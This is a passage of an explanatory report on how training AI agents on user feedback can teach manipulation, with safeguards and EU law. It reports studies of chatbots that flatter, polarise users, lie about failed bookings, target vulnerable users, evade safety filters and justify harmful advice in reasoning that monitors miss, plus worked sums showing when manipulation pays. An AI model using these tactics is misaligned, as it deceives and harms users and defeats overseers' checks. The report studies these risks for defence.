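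Users may also respond well to an agent that is gaming its reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot partly on predictions of which replies would receive a heart. They call the heart an implicit signal, although tapping one is an explicit rating. People often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version trained hardest on hearts received 28 per cent more of them than the baseline. It said "bye" in 2.8 per cent of replies, up from 0.72 per cent, and sometimes repeated it turn after turn. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and its average score from a separate helpfulness model fell by 16 per cent.

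The farewells probably earned few of the extra hearts. If they remained twice as likely as the average reply to receive one, about two more farewells per hundred replies would raise the total by only about 2 per cent. Han and colleagues believe the training mainly made the chatbot's tone more cheerful, and suspect that this increased engagement. But the total still rose despite the farewells, so a developer who looked only at hearts would have released the version with the most visible gaming. Han and colleagues found the problem by reading conversations and counting phrases.

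OpenAI released an update to its chat model GPT-4o in April 2025 after a similar test. In *Expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI says that in live tests it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, comparisons between answers, and usage patterns. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, some testers had felt the model was slightly "off", but positive results from users persuaded the company to launch it. As Cursor's argument predicts, users did notice the problem, but they complained that the model was obsequious only after the measurements had counted in the update's favour.

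## How the same rewards can teach an agent to manipulate users

The reward comes from the user's reactions, so training can raise it by changing the user as well as by improving the agent. For example, a user might send more of her phone assistant's drafts because the drafts have improved or because she has come to doubt her own wording. The log contains the same behavior in both cases, so training rewards them equally.

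The agent can learn to change the user without planning to. It only has to try an action that happens to change her, and training has to credit that action with her later reactions. Whether training does this depends largely on the *horizon*, the length of time over which the agent is trained to maximise rewards.

### Investing in dependence

Suppose the assistant deals with the user ten times, and each draft she sends earns 1. If it simply offers drafts and she sends half of them, it earns on average

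10 × 0.5 = 5

Now suppose it spends the first round telling her that the reply she has typed sounds rude. It offers no draft and earns nothing, but she loses confidence and sends 70 per cent of the next nine drafts:

0 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.3

A bandit compares only the immediate rewards, 0.5 and 0, so it learns to offer the draft. An agent trained on the whole sequence learns to criticise her first. Over three rounds, offering the draft first still earns more in total, 1.5 against 1.4, but over four rounds criticising first earns more, 2.1 against 2.0. With discounting, criticising first still earns more over ten rounds if the discount factor γ is above about 0.73, and γ is usually close to 1.

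A short horizon removes only the incentive to change the user now for reward in later rounds, as when an agent upsets the user first and then collects reward for relieving the distress. If the remark about rudeness came with a draft and made the user more likely to send it, the reward would arrive in the same round, and a bandit would learn to make such remarks too. Flattery can also be learned this way, because it is often rewarded immediately.

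### When short-horizon training fails

Training an agent only on immediate rewards therefore looks like a partial safeguard. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how reliable it is in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learning system changes the data it will later receive, for example by changing its users. An incentive to cause this shift can exist without affecting what the agent learns, as it does for the bandit above. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and they looked for training methods that reveal it.

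In one of their tests, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperation stands for the investment. Defecting always earns an immediate 0.5 more than cooperating, but an agent that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers trained the agents to maximise only the immediate reward, so the agents should have learned to defect.

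With the simplest training methods, the agents almost never cooperated. They often cooperated under population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. An agent that has been cooperating is already benefiting from its earlier moves when the agents are compared, so it scores well and is copied. Each agent learned only from immediate rewards, but this selection favoured agents that accepted less reward now for more later.

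Another method, Q-learning, failed without any selection. It estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and the researchers set it to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs, the agent still cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It could not see its previous move but usually repeated it, so most of the cooperation in its experience followed cooperation and earned 0, while most of the defection followed defection and earned −0.5. This made cooperating look about as good as defecting. An assistant could make a similar mistake. If weeks of flattery have already made a user more receptive, the assistant may attribute her warm reply to today's compliment instead of the earlier ones.

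The result for population-based training matters more to companies because they also select among agents. Suppose a developer trains every version of an assistant as a bandit, then keeps whichever version brings most users back after 30 days. Selection then favors behavior that brings users back over 30 days, even though each version was trained only on immediate rewards. Krueger and colleagues worked only with small simulations, so the claim that this happens in products is an inference.

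They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another agent receives the later rewards its actions produce. This mostly worked in the simple tests. It did not work well in a simulated news service, where showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users came back more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training predicted clicks more accurately in this simulation, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. The researchers had built the articles' influence on users into the simulation, so the experiment tests how far training exploits that influence, but not how much influence a real news service has.

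### Recommenders that shift tastes

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a precise test for whether an agent is exploiting its influence on users' preferences. The test compares the trained policy with the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on those preferences. If the two policies differ in any situation, the agent is exploiting its influence. Developers can't observe a world where recommendations have no such effect, so in practice the test requires a simulation.

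In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, an agent recommended 30 political articles to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for the other two sources. Based on studies of social media, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that articles from the opposing side made partisan users more partisan.

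The agent, trained by Q-learning with a long horizon, used roughly the first quarter of the articles to identify the user's political side. For the next quarter, it mostly showed her articles from the opposing side, although she seldom clicked on them. It spent the second half showing her articles from her own side, which she now clicked on more often. It did the same to right-wing users, with the sides reversed. The centrist was the only user the agent did not manipulate, because its choices had no noticeable effect on her preferences.

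A crude rule that chose sources at random for the first ten articles, then stuck with the one that had earned the most clicks, earned about as much reward as the trained agent. A developer could therefore have avoided the polarisation with little loss of reward in this simulation, but the agent learned to polarise users every time the researchers repeated the training.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured what users lose when an agent changes their tastes. They represented a simulated user's preferences as a vector u and each item as a vector x. The item's value to the user is uᵀx, which is largest when the two vectors point the same way. Users whose preferences lay in certain directions chose more predictably, so an agent could get more engagement by shifting users' preferences toward those directions.

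The researchers then valued the chosen items in three ways, using the user's preferences at the time, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have developed if she had seen random recommendations.

| Training | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
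| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon agent got 31 per cent more engagement than the short-horizon one, but its recommendations had no value when judged by the users' original preferences. The short-horizon agent also shifted users' preferences, though less, so shortening the horizon reduced the problem without removing it.

The agent in the last row had all three values in its reward, and it kept users much closer to where they would otherwise have been. Carroll and colleagues describe the drop in engagement as slight, but 5.28 is 30 per cent below 7.49, a difference that would matter to a company that sells advertising. They acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon agent would act on its incentive to manipulate, and real settings may differ.

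### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Those agents could only choose items from a list, but a chatbot can also lie, reassure and argue. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four settings.

| Setting | What tended to earn approval | What the chatbot learned |
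|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for something harmful that the user wants to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage her |
| Booking a trip | A successful booking, although the booking tool returns an error | Claim success, or talk her out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | Whatever leads her to try it, because she then enjoys it and rates later answers well | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement with her views | Agree, however extreme the view |

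The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the answers. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the current chatbot and picked out those with especially good or bad ratings. They then trained the chatbot on these with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which makes approved answers more probable and disapproved answers less probable without needing two answers to the same request. The updated chatbot produced the conversations for the next round.

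The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. All of these models are now old, but Williams and colleagues blame the imperfect feedback rather than any weakness of the model or training method. They expect stronger training methods to make the manipulation more effective.

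The booking assistant is the closest to an ordinary interface agent. The user couldn't see the tool's error message and tended to rate the chatbot badly if it mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, to question whether she should travel, or to carry on as if it hadn't tried to book. A real traveller might not discover the lie until she got to the airport, long after her positive rating had been added to the training data.

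The chatbots learned all of this from rewards that covered only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly. Most of the tactics earned approval immediately. The advice setting comes closest to delayed reward, because the chatbot first influences what the user does and receives approval afterwards, but Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic.

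### Targeting two users in a hundred

Few real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a group of users in which only 2 per cent would. The background given to the chatbot suggested that these users were gullible or overdependent and that the others were independent. The chatbot learned to encourage the vulnerable users and give the rest appropriate advice. The result held even when the background did not describe anyone as gullible.

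A simplified calculation shows why the sensible majority did not protect the others. Suppose 98 of every 100 users approve only of good advice and 2 approve only of encouragement. A chatbot earns 98 thumbs-up if it gives everyone good advice and 2 if it gives everyone encouragement. If it can tell the groups apart, it earns 100 by giving each group the response that group approves of. The two extra thumbs-up come from the users it harms, and a developer who looks at average approval sees a small improvement.

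Standard tests did not detect the problem either. The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. When 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable, the scores showed no difference. This makes sense, because such benchmarks are unlikely to contain the cues that triggered the behaviour.

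One of the two remedies the researchers tried was adding general safety examples to the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer might have concluded that the chatbot had become safer.

The other remedy was to have a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. This often helped, but no version of it was consistently best. One version kept the rejected conversations as negative examples, much as Cursor did with Composer's broken calls. In the booking setting, filtering could stop the lies about successful bookings, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. In therapy talk, the filter detected most harmful answers, but borderline answers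 with good ratings got through, and the chatbot learned from them to behave harmfully in general.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning might also mislead a developer. When the researchers let a therapy chatbot reason in private before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, although its training had not included such reasoning. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, so this is weak evidence of why the chatbot gave the advice. But it suggests that a monitor looking for openly malicious reasoning would miss most cases.

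### From thumbs to behaviour

Those ratings were all explicit, and none came from real people. The mechanism should still carry over to implicit signals, because training uses only a number, and a 1 for a thumbs-up has the same effect as a 1 for a draft the user sent. If users stay longer, accept more or smile more when an agent deceives them, training on those signals should teach it to deceive. A simulation can't show how often real users react that way. The experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which students approved more incorrect programs, is better evidence about people, but those students also gave explicit judgements.

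Implicit signals might make targeting easier because there are so many more of them. Suppose an assistant has a million conversations, 2 per cent of them with vulnerable users, and users rate 2 per cent of conversations. Vulnerable users then provide about 400 ratings, but almost 20,000 behavioural signals if nearly every conversation produces one. But behaviour can also reveal harm that a rating misses. The traveller with no booking will not change her thumbs-up, but she may cancel her subscription. A reward that includes cancellations could penalise the lie if the developer can trace the cancellation back to it.

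### Evidence from chat products

The company Chai, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, has trained on this kind of behaviour. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes reward models that learned from whether a user continued the conversation, whether she asked for a different reply, and how many stars she gave. At each turn, the chatbot generated several replies and the app sent the one with the highest predicted reward. The chatbot's parameters did not change. In live tests, the method made conversations up to 70 per cent longer and increased the number of users who came back by more than 30 per cent.

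In the simplest version of the reward, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it. The last reply in every conversation was therefore a failure, even if it wished the user good night as they went to bed, and a reply that kept them from leaving was a success. Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk for longer because they find the chatbot captivating. They show that selecting replies with a reward learned largely from users' behaviour increased engagement, but they did not measure manipulation, so we can't tell from their results whether manipulation contributed to the increase.

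De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how AI companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o chat with six apps, 200 times each, and sent a farewell after four exchanges. Two of the researchers then judged whether the app's answer was emotionally manipulative, for instance by accusing the user of leaving too soon or pleading with her to stay. The share of manipulative answers was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai, 13.5 for Chai and zero for Flourish, a wellness app. The paper's average of 37 per cent excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31 per cent.

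They also tested the tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. After a neutral farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages. When the companion hinted that it had one more thing to say, they sent an average of 3.60. Tactics based on guilt or force had smaller effects, but all of them increased the number of messages. Curiosity and anger helped to explain the increases, but enjoyment did not, which counts against the assumption that people stay because they are captivated. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative farewell. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that she was leaving. Chai's simplest rule would still have counted the message that prompted this reply as a success.

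A reward for continued conversation would therefore favour these tactics, but an audit of what apps write cannot show where the tactics came from. A company might have put them in the chatbot's instructions, or the chatbot might have learned them from fiction, where characters often beg each other to stay. Chai has published a method that rewards engagement, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps that used the tactics, so the audit doesn't support a simple link between engagement training and manipulation. Engagement training could still be a cause, because Chai described its method two years before the audit and the other companies may use similar methods.

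Such tactics may also backfire over a longer period. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. Rewarding an agent for longer conversations would encourage these tactics, but rewarding it when the user is still there a month later might discourage them, so a longer horizon is not always worse for the user.

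The best-documented link between user feedback and a change in a deployed chatbot's behaviour comes from the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI said the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout.

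OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It calls this explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not report a comparison between versions trained with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. User feedback is therefore a plausible contributing cause, and OpenAI is well placed to judge, but its account does not isolate the effect of that feedback. The feedback also consisted of explicit ratings rather than implicit signals.

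In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether that helps depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. A chatbot that urged someone to quit her job on impulse might score badly if OpenAI asked users a month later whether the advice had been good. But if OpenAI counted how often users came back, it would treat a user as satisfied even if she returned because she no longer trusted herself to write a text message.

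### Influence that users would welcome

The ten-round calculation could also describe harmless behaviour. Suppose the assistant spends the first round showing the user how to give it clearer instructions, and she sends 70 per cent of later drafts because they now express what she means. The total is again 6.3, and she would probably be glad of the lesson. A bandit would never learn to give the lesson, because the lesson itself earns no reward. Krueger and colleagues likewise point out that a collision alarm is supposed to change what drivers do. A long horizon creates an incentive to change users, and the acceptance rate doesn't show whether they would welcome or resent the change.

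People's preferences also change without an agent's influence. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics on her own. A recommender that kept using an old model of her tastes would serve her badly. Carroll and colleagues tried to account for such changes by comparing users with others who had seen random recommendations, but this only roughly approximates natural change because random recommendations also influence people. Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing an agent's incentive to change preferences from giving it an incentive to preserve them. An agent with an incentive to preserve them might benefit from withholding a good argument from its user, in case the argument changed her mind.

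Going back to explicit ratings would not solve the problem either. Williams and colleagues trained only on explicit ratings, and they expect that chatbots can also learn to exploit paid raters and the AI models that developers use as judges. The main difference is that an assistant with access to a user's messages and calendar can learn which tricks work on people like her. A chatbot usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

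## Safeguards in training, measurement and law

Cursor repaired Composer's reward after each exploit, and bias correction can improve an estimate of satisfaction, but neither stops an agent from earning reward by changing the user. Filtering is not reliable either, since the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained sometimes switched to subtler manipulation. Other safeguards include changing what training rewards and checking the result with measures that training never uses. Consent and law limit which reactions the developer may record.

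### Short horizons and an overseer's forecast

Training on immediate rewards removes the incentive to make a user dependent for the sake of later rewards, but a longer horizon can discourage other harmful tactics. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but makes the reader trust later recommendations less. They note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

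Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the short horizon but add an overseer's forecast. The agent maximises

immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must not base it on what actually happens next, because the agent could then earn approval by influencing those events.

In the earlier ten-round example, offering a draft earns an immediate reward of 0.5. Teaching the user to give clearer instructions earns no immediate reward, but leads her to send about 1.8 more drafts over the next nine rounds (9 × 0.2), so an overseer might give it 1.8. Telling her that her reply sounds rude leads to as many extra sends, but an overseer who understands why she sends them can give it 0, so the assistant would learn to teach her and not to insult her.

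Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested MONA without real users. In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

The method does not prevent manipulation that is rewarded within a single step, such as telling a user what she wants to hear, and the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer. It may also rule out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. For that reason, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues do not recommend it for today's systems, where they consider the risks limited.

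### Cutting one route to the reward

A developer can also remove a particular kind of influence from the objective. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of an agent's environment *delicate* if it is hard to specify what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. They suggest a person's political beliefs as an example. For the phone assistant, it might be the user's confidence in her own wording. The assistant can then increase its reward by two routes:

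- Action → clearer instructions → better drafts → more drafts sent → reward
- Action **—cut—** user's confidence in her own wording → more drafts sent → reward

The training software removes the second route by calculating the reward with the user's confidence set to what it would have been after a default action, such as offering an ordinary draft. Criticising her reply then earns 0 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 over ten rounds, less than the 5 for offering drafts throughout. Teaching her to give clearer instructions still earns 6.3 because it uses the first route.

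This removes the incentive to change her confidence, but the agent may still change it by accident or benefit if it changes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person had stayed put, so it takes the long path. But if it pushes the person in by mistake, it will take the short path.

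They also tested the method in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built, where selection among recommenders changed users' interests. They scored each recommender as if those interests had instead followed one of three baselines: the users' starting interests, the interests they would have developed under random recommendations, or those given by a simple rule for how interests change. All three baselines slowed the change in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time.

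None of them stopped the simulated users' interests from changing, because the users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat. The method therefore makes an agent safe only if its unintended effects are mostly harmless. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call this condition stability and consider it hard to prove.

The developer also has to decide what is delicate, measure it, and estimate what would have happened after the default action. Experiments alone generally can't provide that estimate beyond a single step, so the method depends on a simulation or further assumptions. A simulation that models the user's confidence incorrectly could leave part of the second route open.

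### Penalising changes in preferences

Instead of cutting a route, a developer can make the agent pay for using it. In the recommender simulation where a penalty kept users' tastes close to a baseline, Carroll and colleagues measured the change in taste as

Σ (value under current preferences − value under baseline preferences)

The sum is over the items the user chose. It is large if she now likes those items but would not have liked them with her baseline preferences.

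Companies cannot observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from what simulated users saw and chose, then trained recommenders on this model. They scored each recommender by adding up the three values used earlier, which were based on current preferences, initial preferences and preferences after random recommendations. The penalised recommender scored 15.5, close to the 16.1 it scored when trained with the true simulated users. The model was much less accurate about a recommender trained without the penalty, which did more harm. It estimated that recommender's score at 7.2, when the true score was 3.4, but still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

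The choice of baseline is partly an ethical question. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to order fast food. The researchers compare eight ways to decide which preferences should count and find problems with all of them. The table applies five of these to Alice's case.

| Preferences that count | Problem |
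|---|---|
| Alice's at each moment | The assistant can gain by soothing her worries about her health |
| Alice's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if she ends up approving of the result |
| Alice's at the start | The assistant holds her to the diet even if she has good reasons to give it up |
| Those she would have developed without the assistant | The assistant gets no credit for helping her reach better ones |
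| All of them: the assistant must do at least as well as inaction by every one | Doing nothing may be the only option |

The last rule is the safest, but it would make many assistants useless. The others all carry some risk of harmful influence, and the mathematics does not determine which risk is acceptable.

### Limiting drift from the starting model

A simpler safeguard penalises the agent for behaving differently from the model it started as. The developer doesn't have to say which differences are bad. With a common form of this penalty, the best policy π satisfies

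π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β)

where π₀ is the starting policy, r(a) is the reward for action a, and β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a companion chatbot initially pleads with 1 per cent of users who say goodbye, and pleading receives a reward 1 higher than a neutral farewell. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of pleading by about 7.4, which raises the share to 7 per cent. With β = 0.1, the share rises to more than 99 per cent. A strong penalty limits this increase, but it also limits useful changes that receive the same reward.

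The penalty is used because a proxy may track the true reward while the agent behaves as it did at the start, then stop tracking it as the agent changes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) recommends limiting changes in how often the agent reaches each situation and acts in a given way there, rather than only changes in its choices within a situation. This matters because one slightly different reply can lead to a very different conversation. In its experiments, the limit prevented reward hacking and still let the true reward rise. A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), explains that the agent should stay closer to its starting behaviour when the proxy correlates only weakly with the true reward. To estimate that correlation, a developer needs some independent evidence of satisfaction.

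A limit on drift can also fail in practice. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained chatbots for Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health app. The reward combined 26 predictions about users' behaviour, such as whether they would express appreciation, gain an insight or return to the app. One of the methods that compared the chatbot with its starting model still produced a chatbot that kept repeating a filler token. In simulation, its users wrote 5.5 fewer words per message and complained more. Yet a separate model predicted that the share of users who returned would rise by 7 percentage points.

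### Distress as a reason to stop

Lower distress in users' messages can be a misleading reward for a mental-health chatbot. When Zhu and colleagues selected replies only for getting simulated users to agree, the share of users' messages that showed distress fell by 2.9 percentage points, and the messages became 2.4 words shorter. They conclude that users were disclosing less, not feeling better. Selecting replies that drew longer messages raised distress by 2.4 points, because users dwelt on their problems.

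Users may express more distress because a conversation is helping them, as when someone begins to talk about a bereavement. When the researchers selected replies for signs of therapeutic progress, users expressed both more insight and more negative emotion.

In a live trial, Zhu and colleagues instead planned to stop if distress or complaints rose. A stopping rule outside the reward gives the agent no credit for reducing distress further, so it creates less incentive to keep users quiet. But a chatbot that discouraged people from talking about their problems would still pass the trial, so the developer should also track how much users disclose. Repeated trials can also weaken the rule, because a developer who keeps trying new versions until one passes may select a version whose users hide their distress.

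### Keeping some measures out of training

The Ash trial lasted three weeks, with about 6,700 users for each version. The share of users who came back after a week was 2.6 percentage points higher with the new version. Zhu and colleagues did not use changes in symptoms as a measure, because questionnaires burden users and many people drop out before completing them. They cite a study of the same app in which people who used it more also improved more in their depression scores. But people who are improving may be more willing to keep using an app. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) warns that training on retention and engagement often fails to address addiction and weakened relationships, and can make them worse.

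A developer therefore needs some measures that it never uses in the reward. For the phone assistant, the developer might survey users a month later on whether they regret any messages the assistant drafted. For a coding agent, the developer might measure how much of the agent's work is still in use after several releases, as long as the reward does not include a similar measure.

Surveys can also be part of training. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, used them to train a recommender at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Once viewers had watched at least seven seconds or half of a video, the app sometimes asked them, "Are you satisfied with this video?" It showed the question on about 0.5 per cent of views, and viewers clicked on it less than 2 per cent of the time, so fewer than one view in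 10,000 produced an answer.

To stop behavioural data from swamping these answers, Li, He and colleagues trained a separate part of the model on them. The software minimised

behaviour loss + λ₁ × survey loss + λ₂ × alignment loss

The first term makes the main ranking fit what viewers do. The second trains the separate part to predict which videos viewers say they like, and the third moves the main ranking towards those predictions. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the survey terms matter.

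In a seven-day live test in two settings, the measure of satisfied answers rose by 0.9 and 0.5 per cent, and the measure of dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7 and 1.1 per cent. Watch time rose by about 0.5 per cent in both settings. This suggests that a recommender can improve survey results without reducing engagement. But because the survey was also a training target, better answers are not independent evidence that viewers were better off. The question was about the video they were watching, so it could not measure later regret about an evening spent on the app.

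A survey held out of training has to ask users about something different from the survey used in training, preferably at a later time. Holding out a random half of the same answers would not be enough, because an agent that has learned to get good answers from one half will probably get them from the other. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes turning long-term effects, such as the loss of users' own skills, into rewards or constraints for training. This might reduce those effects, but the developer would then need other measures to check whether it worked.

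Long-term surveys also have practical problems. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes POPROX, a news recommender for research that regularly surveys its users. The surveys can cover long-term effects, such as whether the system helps people understand and develop their interests. The team kept the surveys short, with one question per topic, but very few people answered the weekly ones. The team is considering incentives, but these might not remove the response bias that also affects ratings.

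### Harm that an average hides

Even a good measure can mislead if the developer looks only at the average. Suppose an update lowers the benefit to 2 per cent of users by 0.5 and raises it for everyone else by 0.02. The average change is

0.98 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0096

The average rises by about 0.01, and 98 per cent of users are better off. But each of the remaining 2 per cent loses 25 times as much as any other user gains. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained learned to target a minority of this size.

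Measuring vulnerable users separately can reveal the harm with far less data. Suppose the update raises the share of vulnerable users who later regret following the assistant's advice from 5 to 25 per cent, while the share among other users stays at 5 per cent. The overall rate rises only to 5.4 per cent. By the sample-size formula used earlier for acceptance rates, a developer would need about 48,000 survey answers per version to detect the overall increase, but only about 46 per version from vulnerable users to detect the increase among them. If vulnerable users were as likely to respond as everyone else, a general survey would need about 2,300 answers per version to include those 46.

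The developer should choose the groups in advance, since a search through hundreds of groups will find some that appear worse off by chance. She also needs to know who is vulnerable, which may mean collecting sensitive information. The agent should not have access to this information, because the agent could use it to find people to manipulate.

### What users agree to

A company that says only that it uses "interactions" to improve its product has not told users that its software may treat a deleted word or a frown as a judgement. A useful notice would list the signals, state whether the company trains a model on them, and explain how to opt out. Users who opt out should keep the feature, but their data will be missing from later training, and the agent may serve people like them less well. Opting out also doesn't remove what a model has already learned from a user's data, unless the developer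 retrains it without that data.

The Ash trial shows that consent to one use of data may not cover another. When they joined, users opted in to having their de-identified data used for research. But the company assigned them to one of two versions of the chatbot under its terms of service, as part of ordinary product testing. An ethics board reviewed the later analysis as research on existing records and found it exempt. A user could therefore have agreed to research without realising that the company might test a differently trained chatbot on them.

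In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data and to tell people the purpose. If a company relies on "legitimate interests" instead of consent, people have a right to object. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive in November 2025, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes those changes as still under negotiation.

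### Manipulation and emotion under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the aim or only the effect, which matters because an agent trained on implicit feedback may learn to manipulate people without being told to. But the Act refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, so it is arguable whether the ban covers techniques that emerge from training. The significant-harm requirement also probably excludes many minor tactics, such as a companion app getting someone to send three more messages after they say goodbye.

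The European Commission explained the bans in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that the guidelines are not legally binding. ThePrint's examples of banned practices include designs that manipulate users into large financial commitments and applications that exploit people's age, disability or economic situation.

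A separate ban covers software that infers emotions from biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The law firm Freshfields notes that, according to the guidelines, the ban also covers inferring intentions, and that typing patterns count as biometric data. CMS, another law firm, writes in its summary, *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, that the ban does not apply to emotions inferred from written text. The table shows how these rules would affect an assistant at work if neither exception applied.

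| What the assistant does | Covered by the ban? |
|---|---|
| Infers anger from a worker's face or voice | Yes |
| Infers frustration from her typing rhythm | Yes |
| Infers frustration from the words she types | No, because it uses text |
| Detects that she is tired from her face | No, because fatigue is not an emotion |
| Records that she rejected a suggestion | No, if it infers no emotion or intention |

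CMS includes satisfaction in its list of emotions, so an employer could not use an assistant that learned from whether its workers' faces looked satisfied. The assistant could still infer satisfaction from their messages, although the words might be just as revealing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a practice outside the ban may still break other laws, such as the GDPR.

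Outside workplaces and schools, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but requires whoever deploys it to inform the people exposed to it. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July gave some providers of systems that generate synthetic content until 2 December 2026 to comply with one of these duties. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says that this delay does not apply to the other transparency duties. The amendments also postponed the stricter requirements for many high-risk systems, a category that includes emotion recognition. The National Law Review gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027.

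### Brain data and companion chatbots

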